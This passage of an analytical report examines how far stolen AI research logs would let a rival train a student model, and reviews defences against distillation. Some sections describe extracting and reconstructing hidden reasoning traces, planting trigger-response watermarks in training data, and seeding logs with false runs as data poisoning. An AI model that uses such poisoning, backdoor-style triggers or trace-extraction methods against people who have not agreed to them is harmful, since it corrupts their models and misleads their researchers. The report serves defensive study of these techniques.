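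The difference arose during the run, as one would expect if practice had taught the student to keep improving its work. But this is one contest that Du and colleagues chose as an example, and it doesn't show whether the copying student had drifted into unfamiliar situations or had run out of ideas. Starting both students from the middle of the teacher's runs would help to separate the two explanations. If drift were the main problem, the copying student should then do nearly as well as the one that had practised.

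According to *Frontis-MA1*, SFT on a stronger teacher's solutions gives the student approaches it wouldn't have tried, and RL then makes the better ones more frequent. If this is right, practice can't easily replace good logs, because RL can only reward what the student sometimes does. *Frontis-MA1* bases this general account on earlier research, and MLExpert's results don't test it.

### Two standard methods that did not help

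Du and colleagues also tried two common forms of RL, starting from the same student. GRPO has the model attempt a task several times and rewards each attempt relative to the others. The other method, a version of PPO, weights each run by its final reward and limits how far one update can change the model. Both gave every step in a run the same credit.

| Training after SFT | Medal rate | Standard error (points) | Medals in 66 attempts |
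|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.1% | 1.5 | 41 |
| GRPO | 56.1% | 5.5 | 37 |
| PPO-style | 60.6% | 4.0 | 40 |
| Windows, without the bonus for improving | 66.7% | 3.0 | 44 |
| Windows, without correction for old data | 65.2% | 5.5 | 43 |
| Full method | 72.7% | 2.6 | 48 |

Neither standard method helped. Both scored lower than no RL at all, but the differences are too small to show that they did harm. The PPO-style student won one fewer medal, and the GRPO student won four fewer, a difference about the size of its standard error. The full method's lead over them is more reliable, at about two and a half standard errors or more. Its lead over the two partial versions could be due to chance, so the table doesn't show which of its features mattered.

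One likely reason for the failures is that a single score doesn't show which of a run's thousands of steps were useful, since a run that won gold may include hours of useless work and a failed one may include an excellent diagnosis. GRPO also gets no training signal when all its attempts at a contest earn the same reward, because it learns by comparing their rewards.

Windows also speed up training. Each attempt involves training machine-learning models, which makes ordinary RL prohibitively slow, according to *Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2026). With GRPO, the part of the system that updates the student spent an average of 88 per cent of its time waiting for runs to finish. Windows cut this to 39 per cent by letting it learn from each experiment as soon as the result came in. If all the methods had the same total time, GRPO's student got much less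 training.

Because the student keeps learning during a run, it may no longer make the same choices by the time a window reaches the trainer. Du and colleagues correct for this token by token. If the older version gave a token a probability of 0.5 and the current one gives it 0.25, the token counts half as much. If the current probability has fallen to 0.05, a tenth of what it was, they leave the token out of that part of the update.

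A rival with stolen logs, contest-like tasks and plenty of chips would therefore still need some skill to improve its student model beyond what imitation achieves. The usual methods might not improve the model at all, even after the rival had spent a lot on experiments.

### Tests beyond Kaggle

Du and colleagues also tested MLExpert on three other kinds of work.

| Test | Size | Base model | After SFT | After RL |
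|---|---|---|---|---|
| NatureBench Lite: matched the published result | 10 tasks, one evaluation | 4 | Not reported | 7 |
| NatureBench Lite: beat it by more than 10% | The same 10 tasks | 0 | Not reported | 5 |
| MLS-Bench-Lite: average score from 0 to 1 | 12 tasks | 0.322 | Not reported | 0.425 |
| Program for solving maths problems: accuracy | One program per model, 90 problems tried three times | 23.3% | 38.1% | 43.7% |

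NatureBench Lite asks an agent to equal or beat the results of scientific papers within four hours. Chance could easily explain the rise from four matches to seven, but it is less likely to explain the rise from zero clear wins to five. The tasks were also fairly familiar, since the training data included 224 runs on tasks that Du and colleagues had built the same way from other Nature-family papers. Nex-N2.5-mini, another model of the same size, matched the published result on eight tasks, one more than MLExpert, but clearly beat it on only two.

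MLS-Bench-Lite is closer to what a laboratory's researchers do. The agent tries to improve one part of an existing machine-learning method, such as how a language model decides which hidden words to fill in first. MLExpert scored higher than the base model on ten of the 12 tasks, lower on one and the same on one. Four tasks, including one on finding causes in data where the base model scored zero, accounted for 87 per cent of the total gain. The improvement on most of the others was slight.

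In the last test, the agent had four hours to write a program that uses a small, fixed model, GPT-4.1-nano, to solve AIME problems. The program could rephrase the question, ask for several answers, check them and take a vote, but it could call the small model at most ten times per problem. The agent developed the program on the 2025 problems, and Du and colleagues scored it on those from 2023, 2024 and 2026. The small model solved 20.0 per cent of the problems when asked directly and 23.3 per cent with the base model's program.

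Of the three tests, only this one has a separate score for the student trained by imitation alone. The two SFT stages account for 14.8 of the 20.4 points gained, almost three-quarters, although none of the contest or science runs involved designing such programs. RL added the other 5.6 points, but the resulting program made 8.4 calls per problem instead of 3.5, so part of that gain may come from extra computing. Each model produced only one final program, and another attempt might have produced a much better or worse one. Still, the test gives some evidence that imitation alone can teach a student something it can use on a new kind of problem, which a thief with logs but no environments would need.

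## Large Discovery Models: training on a ledger of experiments and results

Cai et al. and Du et al. trained student models to copy a teacher's steps. A research log is also a ledger of the changes an agent tried and how each turned out. Training on this ledger might make a student better at choosing experiments, a skill that step-by-step copying teaches only weakly.

In *Large Discovery Models*, Yu, Song and colleagues (2026) trained a model on similar data, a ledger of experiments and results. One of their tests is AutoResearch, the script-tuning task that Cai and colleagues also used. Each experiment trains a small language model for five minutes and is scored by validation bits per byte (lower is better).

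### How the search uses the ledger

A language model picks out settings in the script that could change, such as the learning rate or the width of the network, and proposes a batch of new combinations. A second model, the surrogate, then decides which one to run. The surrogate is a statistical model (a Gaussian process) fitted to the results in the ledger. For any untried combination, it gives a predicted improvement, μ, and an uncertainty, σ. One of the rules that Yu, Song and colleagues use to rank the combinations is

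score = μ + √β × σ

where β controls how much the search favours uncertain options. Suppose √β is 1. One change has a predicted improvement of 0.004 and an uncertainty of 0.001, and another has 0.002 and 0.005. Their scores are 0.005 and 0.007, so the search runs the second change, which will probably help less but will teach more. The result goes into the ledger and the surrogate's predictions change accordingly. If progress stalls, the language model can add new settings to the search.

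Yu, Song and colleagues also ran a coding agent without a surrogate. It read its own results and kept notes on what it had learned and what had failed. After 875 experiments its best score was about 0.956, while the system with the surrogate reached a better score of 0.934 on the same kind of chip. The agent spent roughly its last 500 experiments on small variations of one design. Each result seems to come from a single search, but the comparison suggests that a ledger is more useful when a statistical model is used to analyze it.

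### What the student trained on

The teacher was DeepSeek V4 Flash, which proposed changes in searches like these, and the student was Qwen3.5-9B, an open model with 9 billion weights. Each training example begins with the changes tried so far and their results. The student then learns to write a short rationale and the next change to try. The loss is

L = −Σ w × [log p(rationale | ledger) + log p(change | ledger, rationale)]

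This is the usual imitation loss with a weight, w, that grows exponentially with the surrogate's score. If three proposals in the same round score 0, 1 and 2, they could get weights of 9, 24 and 67 per cent. (A trainer can get the same effect by sampling proposals in those proportions.)

The student therefore learns mostly from proposals that looked worth trying, whether or not anyone ran them. Results, good or bad, appear only in the ledger it reads before proposing a change, so it never has to predict them and doesn't learn to repeat failed changes.

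The failures still matter because the rationales depend on them. In one example, the teacher writes that 15 rounds have passed without improvement and that the 18 results so far differ by only about 0.0002, which is probably noise. It concludes that adjusting the current settings further will not help and tries a new one. A ledger of improvements alone would omit those 15 rounds. Yu, Song and colleagues report that 97.2 per cent of the rationales are similarly based on observed outcomes.

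A stolen log would contain the ledger and the change the agent chose, but probably not the proposals it rejected or a surrogate's scores for them. A thief could approximate these without running new experiments by fitting a surrogate to the logged results and using it to score alternatives generated by the thief's own model. The log would have to include failures, since a surrogate fitted only to successes would have little evidence of where results get worse.

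### Results on AutoResearch

Yu, Song and colleagues compared the student with the original model over 80 rounds of search. They tested each model with and without a written rationale before the proposed change.

| Model proposing the changes | Writes a rationale first | Best bits per byte |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B before training | No | 0.9965 |
| Qwen3.5-9B before training | Yes | 0.9825 |
| Fine-tuned student | No | 0.9829 |
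| Fine-tuned student | Yes | 0.9788 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B, for reference | Not stated | 0.9801 |

Fine-tuning without reasoning did no better than letting the original model reason. The two scores differ by 0.0004, similar to the variation of about 0.0003 to 0.0005 between repeats of the same program elsewhere in the paper. Reasoning alone accounts for 0.0140 of the total improvement of 0.0177, and fine-tuning on top of reasoning added the other 0.0037, about a fifth.

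That last gain is larger than the noise in a single result, but a whole search can also do well by luck, and Yu, Song and colleagues report no repeats of these searches. All five scores are much worse than the main system's 0.934. A limit of 30 seconds per experiment appears in one training rationale, so these searches may have used shorter runs than the main system did.

The surrogate helped choose which experiments to run in all of these searches. The results therefore show that the student proposed better candidates, but not that it could choose among them alone. The student had also trained on searches of the same kind of program. In another rationale, the teacher observes that smaller batches had reliably helped because they fit more training steps into the time limit. A student could do well on AutoResearch by memorising that finding.

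### Tests on unfamiliar tasks

To test for a more general skill, Yu, Song and colleagues trained a student on searches for better programs and drug molecules, then had it design antibodies. A simulator scored how strongly each design would bind to one of five targets. On four of the five, the student roughly matched one trained on antibodies, which the researchers take as evidence that the search skill transferred.

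The paper's figures make this doubtful. The original model, when it reasoned first, averaged 104.4 across the five targets (higher is better) and the student averaged 104.7, but the original model did better on three of the five. Another student, whose training prompts left out the surrogate's numbers, averaged 106.9 and beat the original model on every target. It had to judge from the results alone, as a student trained on ordinary logs would. But its score comes from one run per target, while the other two models' scores are averages of three.

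The drug-molecule results look stronger. On a molecular task it hadn't trained on, the student averaged 22.3 without reasoning and 26.7 with it, while the original model averaged 16.5 without reasoning, over five runs each. Yu, Song and colleagues don't report the original model's score with reasoning, so the two models can't be compared that way. In AutoResearch, that comparison accounted for most of the gain.

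### Predicting results from 2,653 records

Someone who can predict results can choose experiments better. *TasteVal* (2026), a benchmark that compares how well models and human experts choose experiments, explains that a researcher who can predict an experiment's result doesn't need to run it, and can save computing power for experiments whose results are uncertain.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, tested whether a ledger helps with such predictions. They put the records into the prompt of Claude Opus 5 and left training for future work. The study therefore measures what a thief could gain from putting a ledger in a model's prompt, and gives only indirect evidence of what training on one would add.

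The ledger holds 2,653 records from nine research settings, which took 171,862 hours on H100 chips to produce. The records cover training small language models from scratch, training larger ones further, and making a model run faster. Each record describes the starting model and its training recipe, the exact change to the code or settings, and the measured result. A Large Discovery Model reads some of these records and predicts how much an untested change would help.

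The table compares predicted and actual rankings using Spearman correlation, which is 1 if the two orders are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated. "Nearest neighbours" predicts the median result of the most similar recorded changes. "Ridge regression" fits a weighted sum of each change's features. Both methods used the same records as Claude.

| Setting | Records available | Claude without records | Nearest neighbours | Ridge regression | Claude with records |
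|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training a 100M-weight model | 320 | 0.62 | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.90 |
| Training a diffusion language model | 536 | 0.46 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.78 |
| Teaching a model maths by distillation | 180 | 0.43 | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.70 |
| Reinforcement learning for coding | 34 | 0.48 | 0.29 | 0.48 | 0.62 |
| Making a model run faster | 457 | 0.54 | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.88 |

Claude ranked changes better than both simple methods in all five settings when it had records from the ledger. Without those records, it often did worse than the simple methods, so much of the predictive information was in the ledger.

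Records also mattered more than the choice of model. Wang and colleagues tried 13 language models on the first setting. Their correlations ranged from −0.36 to 0.62 without records and from 0.64 to 0.90 with them, so even the worst model with records slightly outperformed the best without them. A rival with a mediocre model could therefore gain a lot from a stolen ledger, at least when predicting experiments like those in it.

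Models have some ability to predict results without a ledger. Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, asked five models to predict the effects of 269 changes to solutions for old Kaggle contests. Claude Opus 5.5 got the direction right 82 per cent of the time, and its predictions had an R² of 0.49 with the results, meaning the two shared about half their variation. The R² was only 0.18 for GLM-5.3 and 0.13 for Kimi K3, the open-weight models. All five models underestimated large effects. If that also happens in laboratory research, a model without records would probably undervalue the few ideas that matter most.

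### Whether failed experiments are worth stealing

Wang and colleagues recommend keeping records of experiments that didn't improve performance. Their results make this plausible, since a model that must rank good changes above bad ones should benefit from examples of both. But they didn't test whether predictions got worse without the failed experiments, and neither did Yu, Song and colleagues. A direct test would give one model the full ledger and another an equal number of successful records, then compare their predictions.

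*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) is the closest example of training on outcomes. The paper describes a version of GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on 6,000 pairs of past research ideas to predict which worked better. With a tool that looks up relevant papers, the model was right 63.6 per cent of the time on new ideas, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. This result doesn't separate the effect of the training from the effect of looking up papers. Such training needs examples of failures, or at least of ideas that did worse than others, though the worse idea in a pair may still have been good.

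Failures can thus be useful, even though ML-AutoResearch's student models did better when Cai and colleagues discarded unsuccessful runs. A model that is shown a failure before choosing an experiment, or that learns to predict the failure, isn't trained to repeat it. A thief could sensibly remove unsuccessful runs from the data used for imitation and keep the full ledger for prediction.

Some recorded failures would be misleading, because a good idea can fail if an agent implements it badly. Bansal and colleagues had two models carry out the same 66 ideas. For 58 of them, the two results differed by no more than a quarter of the typical spread of outcomes on that task, which suggests that most results depend mainly on the idea, not on which model implements it. But sometimes an agent set its own time limit, stopped before training had finished and submitted a trivial answer. A ledger with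 only the idea and the score would make such an idea look bad. The full trajectory would show what went wrong, so a thief would do better to steal the trajectories along with the ledger.

### Another company's models, data and scale

A rival would want to use the ledger on its own models. Wang and colleagues tested a mild version of this with five small language models of different designs. For each model, Claude read 244 records from the other four and predicted the results of 71 changes. The researchers had removed those changes and their near-duplicates from the records, which a thief wouldn't have to do.

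Claude's average correlation rose from 0.63 without records to 0.73 with them. It rose for all five models, but for two of them the uncertainty range for the improvement includes zero. One of the two was a 190M-weight model, even though the records included experiments on a 100M-weight model from the same family. Nearest neighbours and ridge regression, which had done well within a single setting, fell to 0.36 and 0.25, well below Claude without records.

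Nearest neighbours, one of the simpler methods, went wrong on a variant of Muon, an optimiser (a method for adjusting a model's weights during training). Most changes involving Muon had helped in the other settings, so nearest neighbours predicted that the variant would improve a model called Nanochat by 0.018 bits per byte. But Nanochat already used Muon, and the variant made it worse by 0.036. Claude without records predicted that it would be worse by 0.035. A thief could make the same mistake as nearest neighbours with any improvement that the thief's own model already had. In a real laboratory, the starting point also changes whenever researchers adopt an improvement, so two gains in the same ledger may have different baselines. Wang and colleagues avoided this by measuring every change in a setting from the same starting model.

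Better rankings lead to better choices, but the gain can be small. Wang and colleagues had each method pick three changes out of 16 and measured how far the best of the three fell short of the best of all 16. The average shortfall was 0.0111 bits per byte for random picks, 0.0025 for Claude without records, and 0.0012 for Claude with records from the other four models. Most of the improvement over random picks therefore came from what Claude already knew, and the further 0.0013 gained with the records is smaller than the typical variation of 0.003 to 0.006 between repeats of the same baseline. In a longer test with 24 choices over eight rounds, records from other models raised the best improvement found by 11.6 per cent, compared with 15.8 per cent for records from the same model.

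Prediction is also cheap. Wang and colleagues estimate that predicting 16 changes costs about $6.30, while running one typical experiment costs about $127. Avoiding one bad experiment could save far more when experiments occupy a large cluster for days.

These tests provide little evidence about a large laboratory's ledger. All five models in the transfer test had fewer than 200 million weights, excluding any extra weights for representing words, and one research group ran all the experiments with the same evaluation. Results can easily reverse at another scale. In AutoResearch, making the network narrower improved the score by 0.0109, partly because a narrower network gets through more training steps in five minutes. A company that trains for months would have much less reason to make that change. The agent without a surrogate found that a 14-layer network, which came close to the chip's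 memory limit, did worse than a 12-layer one. A student could learn from this that deeper networks don't help, which might be wrong for a rival with more memory and time.

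## Logs without the exact reasoning: OpenAI's comparison and related tests

A thief might get every command and result in a laboratory's logs but not the agents' reasoning, because the laboratory could store the reasoning separately, keep only a summary, or delete it after a few weeks. Customers of commercial models already face the same limit. When Li, Cao and colleagues trained a student model on maths solutions with the reasoning deleted, it performed worse than before training. But a research log without its reasoning still contains the code, the tool output and the order of the agent's actions, so removing the reasoning may reduce its training value less.

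### Exact traces and summaries

OpenAI made the closest comparison in an internal study, which it described on 20 November 2026. The study tested whether a student model trained on a teacher model's harmless coding and defensive security work would pick up skills that an attacker could use. Every training run began with the same pretrained student. One version trained on what a customer normally sees, which includes only summaries of the teacher's reasoning, while the other trained with the exact reasoning.

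OpenAI tested the students on cybersecurity benchmarks, and those with the exact traces generally did better after SFT, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks*. The students then went through a round of RL, which O’Shei (2026) calls lightweight in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*. After RL, the exact-trace student was ahead only with the most computing power tested and behind when it had less, according to OKdiario's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026). Asianet Newsable also says the advantage appeared only at higher inference budgets, meaning more computing power per task. O’Shei says the exact traces gave a lead after both stages and mentions no such limit, but that account is a short blog post.

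None of the three accounts gives a benchmark score, so the lead after SFT might have been one point or twenty, and the reversal at smaller budgets might be due to chance. According to OKdiario, OpenAI still concludes that protecting the reasoning can limit the transfer of cyberattack skills. The SFT result fits that conclusion, but the RL result fits it only for an attacker who has the largest budget.

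### Why the gap may have shrunk

The gap may narrow partly because RL removes a similar share of each student's failures. Suppose the student trained on exact traces solves 40 of 100 tasks after SFT and the student trained on summaries solves 30. If RL halves each student's failures, they solve 70 and 65, and the lead falls from ten tasks to five. RL also lets a student write its own reasoning and learn from the outcome, so the second student can discover some of the steps the summaries left out.

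Neither effect explains why the exact-trace student fell behind at smaller budgets, but the length of the reasoning might. *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces* (Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov, 2026) found that the hidden reasoning of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini was typically about four times as long as the summary. A student that imitates the full text would write more before it acts. With a budget of 8,000 tokens, for example, a student that needs 12,000 for a task fails, while one that needs only 4,000 can finish.

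But long reasoning should have caused the same trouble after SFT, when the exact-trace student usually did better. RL may have taught the other student to make better use of short reasoning, or it may have made the exact-trace student's reasoning even longer. The published results don't distinguish between these possibilities.

Research agents such as MLExpert usually have large budgets, so the setting where the exact traces kept their lead is probably the most relevant here. A rival without environments for RL would also have to stop after SFT, where the exact traces usually helped. RL can make up for missing reasoning only if a program can score the results. That is possible for many security tasks, such as finding a known flaw, but much harder for deciding which research question to pursue.

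Exact traces could be less valuable to a rival than OpenAI's study suggests. If the study's "pretrained" student had no further training, it hadn't yet learned to reason at length, and the exact traces would have taught it something that a rival's current model already does.

Outsiders are also now less likely to get exact traces without stealing them. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes one attempt, which began in July 2026, to extract them from its models. In OpenAI's tests, automated attacks recovered the reasoning behind an earlier answer 54.0 per cent of the time from GPT-6 Astra and 0.2 per cent from the newer GPT-6.2 Astra. For the request in progress, the rate fell from 22.9 to 0.9 per cent, according to OKdiario.

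### Reconstructed reasoning

A customer who can't extract the reasoning might still make a substitute for it. Zhang and colleagues tested this with a method they call Trace Inversion. A separate model reads a question, the commercial model's answer and, if there is one, the reasoning summary. It writes detailed reasoning that could have led to the answer, and the student trains on this reasoning.

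The table shows results for one student, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. MATH500 consists of competition maths problems, and JEEBench covers physics, chemistry and maths.

| Student's training data | MATH500 | JEEBench | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (the student before training) | 71.2 | 28.3 | 28.9 |
| GPT-5.4 mini's answers | 68.4 | 27.6 | 0.8 |
| GPT-5.4 mini's answers and summaries | 19.8 | 1.6 | 0.0 |
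| GPT-5.4 mini's answers with reconstructed reasoning | 76.0 | 43.7 | 28.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1's answers with its real reasoning | 72.2 | 43.7 | 33.2 |

Most of the gap on JEEBench between training on summaries (1.6) and training on reconstructed reasoning (43.7) probably comes from something going wrong with the summaries. The student scored 28.3 before training, so it is unlikely to have lost nearly all its ability in science. It may instead have started writing answers in a form that the scoring program couldn't read. When Zhang and colleagues trained the same student on DeepSeek-R1's answers with summaries, it scored 63.0 on MATH500 and 24.0 on JEEBench, the latter only 4.3 points below its score before training.

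Compared with the untrained student, which is a fairer baseline, training on reconstructed reasoning added about 5 points on MATH500 and 15 on JEEBench, but nothing on LiveCodeBench, the programming test. Training on DeepSeek-R1's real reasoning worked equally well on JEEBench and better on LiveCodeBench. The model that wrote the reconstructions had been trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, and DeepSeek-R1 is about as good as GPT-5.4 mini at these problems. The student may therefore have learned mostly from DeepSeek-R1 indirectly, through the reconstructions.

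Zhang and colleagues checked this by replacing DeepSeek-R1 with a much weaker model. A student trained directly on the weak model's reasoning scored 63.2 on MATH500 and 19.7 on JEEBench. A student trained on reconstructions based on GPT-5.4 mini's answers and summaries scored 73.2 and 31.6. GPT-5.4 mini's outputs clearly helped, adding 10 to 12 points, but the resulting scores were only 2.0 and 3.3 points above the untrained student's.

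More data might bring larger gains. With the stronger reconstruction model, the student scored 67.0 on MATH500 after training on 5,000 of GPT-5.4 mini's answers, which is worse than with no training, and 80.8 after training on 15,000. The answers cost about $173 per 10,000. Hiding the summaries as well would have helped OpenAI little, because a student trained on reconstructions from the answers alone still scored 71.8 on MATH500 and 41.6 on JEEBench.

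So hiding the reasoning isn't a complete defence for maths and science problems, though the claim in the paper's title is stronger than these gains support.

### Reconstructing a research log

The reconstructions differed a good deal from the real reasoning. Zhang and colleagues could measure the difference for DeepSeek-R1 because its reasoning is public. With the weak model as the starting point, the reconstructions were 81 per cent as long as the real traces and scored 53 out of 100 on a measure of shared tokens. An ordinary model asked to write such reasoning scored 35. The student still did almost as well in maths after training on these reconstructions as after training on the real traces (71.8 against 72.2), but it did worse on JEEBench (36.3 against 43.7).

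Reconstructions from a better model even beat the real traces on MATH500, with a score of 74.4. Zhang and colleagues suggest this is because the real traces contain backtracking and dead ends. A model that knows the answer in advance can write reasoning that leads straight to it.

Hindsight would be a defect in reasoning reconstructed for a research log. The real trace records the agent's reasoning before it saw the result, but a model that reconstructs that reasoning from the whole log also has the result in view. In the invented run, the agent tripled the learning rate because it looked low, and the run then collapsed. The reconstruction might add a doubt about the change that the agent never had. It might also leave out the agent's suspicion that the data were faulty, because the agent later dropped it. A student model trained on such text would learn to write as if it could foresee results,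 which it couldn't do on a new problem.

A trainer can also discard reconstructions that start from a wrong maths answer, but can't filter research runs as reliably because their final results aren't simply right or wrong. If the improvement from 3.20 to 3.11 was noise, the reconstruction would be a persuasive argument for a false conclusion.

### Commands without reasons

A thief could also train a student model on the commands and results alone. The loss for each step is then −log p(aₜ | history), where the history contains no reasoning and the student has to produce the action aₜ directly.

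Suppose that after the collapse, many edits are plausible, so the student gives the teacher's next edit (a longer warm-up) a probability of 0.05, for a loss of 3.00. If the log included the diagnosis that the learning rate rose too fast, the same edit might have a probability of 0.60 and a loss of 0.51. Without the diagnosis, training strongly pushes the student to lengthen the warm-up after such a collapse. The student may then lengthen it even when the cause is faulty data, because it never saw the reasoning that distinguished the two causes.

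Maths results suggest that such training can also make a student less likely to reason before it answers. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, students trained on bare answers lost 3 points on MATH500 when the teacher was GPT-5.4 mini and 10 when it was DeepSeek-R1. But an agent's run, unlike a bare maths answer, consists of many small steps, and the output of each tool call gives the student some of the information that the missing reasoning would have used.

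The research-agent experiments give weak, mixed evidence on whether a student needs its teacher's exact reasoning. ML-AutoResearch's students did well with only GPT-5's short plans. MLExpert, which had its teacher's raw reasoning, improved more than they did, but it was also larger and trained on longer runs. In the tests on experiment ledgers, writing a rationale first helped the student find better settings.

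None of these experiments trained the same student model on the same research runs with and without the reasoning, though MLExpert's data would allow that comparison. For now, the best guess is that removing the reasoning would mainly make the student worse at choosing experiments and interpreting results.

Future logs may contain less usable reasoning even if the laboratory keeps everything. Zhu Wenjia, who works on post-training at ByteDance, expects models to do more of their thinking in internal numbers and less in readable text, which he thinks will make distillation less valuable, according to IT之家's *字节朱文佳回应“Seed 为何不蒸馏”* (2026). Zhu was explaining why ByteDance doesn't distil other companies' models, so he had a reason to play down what distillation offers. If he is right, a rival would gain little more from stealing exact logs than from recording what the agents did, but the laboratory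 would also find it harder to check its own agents.

### Making reasoning hard to learn from

Besides showing or hiding a model's reasoning, a developer can rewrite it so that people can still follow it but a student model learns less from it. Ding, Cui and colleagues (2025) propose one such method, PART, in *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation*. PART makes two changes to a reasoning trace and leaves the final answer unchanged.

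The first change removes self-talk such as "Hmm", "Wait" and "Let's". These words tell a reader almost nothing, but they have a large effect on training. When a student reads a token that the teacher wrote, the training program adjusts the student's scores for all the possible tokens. The squared size of that adjustment is

Σᵢ pᵢ² + 1 − 2p

where p is the probability that the student gave to the teacher's token, and the sum covers the probabilities of every possible token, including that one. Suppose there are only two possible tokens. If the student gave the teacher's token a probability of 0.9, the formula gives 0.82 + 1 − 1.8 = 0.02. If it gave the token 0.1, the result is 0.82 + 1 − 0.2 = 1.62. Taking square roots, the second adjustment is nine times as large as the first. Ding and colleagues found that students keep giving self-talk lower probabilities than the average token throughout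 training, so these words have an outsized influence on what the student learns.

The second change puts each intermediate conclusion before the steps that support it. In the invented run, the agent notices that the adjustments had been growing for a while and then concludes that the rate rose too fast. PART would put the conclusion first. People can follow this order easily, since mathematicians often state a result before proving it. But a language model can do only a limited amount of computation for each token, so it often can't reach a hard conclusion without writing out the steps first, and a student trained on the rewritten trace practises stating the diagnosis before those steps.

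Ding and colleagues checked whether the rewritten traces keep their content. At a moderately strict threshold for similarity, they could match 91 per cent of the original text to passages in the PART version, compared with 18 per cent for a summary. In 124 comparisons by 31 people, most participants found a PART trace about as informative as the original and clearly preferred it to a summary. A small model with 1.5 billion weights does the rewriting, which adds only about 4 per cent to the computation of a model like DeepSeek-R1.

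Rewriting the traces gives only modest protection. A student model with 32 billion parameters scored 54.17 per cent on AIME 2024 after training on the original traces and 46.88 per cent after training on the rewritten ones, a difference of about two problems on the 30-problem contest. In Li, Cao and colleagues' experiment, the instruction-tuned version of the same model scored 16.7 per cent before training. If this student started from a similar level, it kept about four-fifths of the gain. Shuffling the steps at random impairs training more, but it also makes the traces useless to a reader.

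PART's results are compatible with the finding that reconstructions without dead ends are sometimes better training data than real traces. The reconstructions leave out wrong turns, but they still reason first and conclude afterwards, and an example that Zhang and colleagues print is full of "Hmm" and "Wait". PART removes such signs of hesitation and puts the conclusion before the reasoning.

### Rewriting by instruction

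Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, report a much stronger effect. They give the teacher's reasoning to an assistant model and instruct it to make the text less useful for training while keeping the answer correct and the reasoning coherent. Ma and colleagues define success with two conditions:

Acc(student, original) − Acc(student, rewritten) > δ

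Acc(teacher) − Acc(teacher, rewritten) ≤ ε

Acc stands for accuracy. The first condition requires the student's accuracy to fall by more than a large margin, δ. The second allows the accuracy of the teacher's responses to fall by at most a small margin, ε, after rewriting, because honest customers also receive the rewritten text.

A plain instruction for rewriting traces already works well, and an automatic search can improve it. In each round, a model uses the earlier instructions and their scores to propose several new ones. The program then trains a few stand-in students on traces rewritten under each new instruction and scores the instruction by how much accuracy the students lose on average. If one student falls from 60 to 40 per cent and another from 50 to 40, the instruction scores 15.

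The best version reduced student accuracy by up to 61.3 per cent, while the teacher's accuracy stayed the same or rose. Ma and colleagues also found that stronger students lost more, perhaps because they were better at learning the corrupted reasoning. That would hurt a large rival, whose model would be stronger than any of the students in these tests. But 61.3 per cent was the largest drop, and a developer couldn't count on it for a student and subject it hasn't tested.

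Both groups worked with reasoning benchmarks. PART's tests cover maths, programming and science questions, and Ma and colleagues also rewrote single responses to single questions. A research run has hundreds of steps, and a rewriter can't change the commands or tool output without making the record false. Even with the reasoning rewritten, the log would still show which experiment came next and what it produced, so a student could learn much of what it would have learned from the original.

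### What a determined rival could still do

The students in both studies learned by SFT. OpenAI's comparison gives reason to doubt that the damage would last through RL, because practice removed the exact-trace student's lead at all but the largest budget. In RL, the student no longer has to imitate the rewritten text. If it solves a problem by working through the steps before stating a conclusion, training rewards that order.

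Recovery isn't certain, because RL needs some successes to reward. A student whose score fell from 54 to 47 per cent would still succeed often, but one that lost most of its accuracy might not, and RL might then take a long time to repair the harm from the rewritten traces. A rival could also compare the student with its original model and discard the student if it performed worse.

Zhang and colleagues also object that a rival can ignore the displayed reasoning and reconstruct its own from the answers. Rewriting can't prevent this because it has to leave the answers correct. The objection is sound for maths and science problems but weaker for research logs, where a final answer is often just a number or a paper and may not be correct.

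### Watermarks in the training data

Rewriting can also mark traces so that the developer can detect models trained on them. The assistant model rewrites many traces to pair a chosen trigger with a certain response. A student model that trains on enough of these traces learns the pairing. The developer can then give the trigger to a suspect model and check whether the response appears.

A useful watermark has to appear reliably in students that trained on marked text and almost never in others. It also has to barely change the accuracy of either teacher or student, or someone might notice it. Ma and colleagues report that a few questions were enough to detect their watermark, with essentially no false alarms. Older methods mostly rely on slight shifts in how often a model uses particular tokens, and they produce enough false alarms for an accused company to deny the charge. When the watermark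 is an unusual association, the answers to a few questions can be very strong evidence. If an unmarked model gives the associated response by chance 1 per cent of the time, it would give it to three independent questions once in a million trials.

Such evidence would be especially useful after a theft of logs, when the laboratory may know that the logs were taken but not who used them. But the laboratory can only test models it has access to. A rival could keep its research agent for internal use, where the laboratory couldn't test it, and sell a different model to customers.

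The mark would also have to survive the thief's preparation of the data. Cai and colleagues discarded half of GPT-5's runs, so a mark in only a small share of the logs could end up in very few training examples. A thief who replaced the original reasoning with reconstructions might remove the mark altogether. Zhang and colleagues call it an open question whether watermarks survive that replacement and the training after it.

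### Planted runs

Ma and colleagues compare anti-distillation to data poisoning, which means altering training data to damage the model trained on it. Their method can make only limited changes, because paying customers rely on the answers in the rewritten text. No customers would read false runs that a laboratory planted among its logs, so those runs could contain invented results and bad advice, as long as a thief found them believable.

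Planted factual errors might do little harm to a student model trained by imitation, judging by the maths models that learned from wrong answers. Planted runs that teach bad habits, such as never repeating a measurement, would do more damage. A thief who knew what good research looks like might spot those habits, but one who selected runs by recorded score would keep any planted run that scored high enough.

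False results would do more harm in a ledger, where a model uses the results themselves to predict which experiment will work. Suppose a laboratory plants 20 records in which a harmful change to the optimiser appears to help. A model that reads those records may recommend the change repeatedly. The thief could find the false records by repeating the experiments, but that would use the computing power the theft was meant to save. Even a rumour of planted runs might force a thief to check some of the most valuable findings.

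This argument is hypothetical. Ma and colleagues tested responses sent to customers' programs through an API, not false records in an internal store. Planting false runs could also mislead the laboratory's own researchers and agents. The laboratory would therefore need a list of which runs are false, and a thief with wide enough access might steal that list too.

### The laboratory needs the originals

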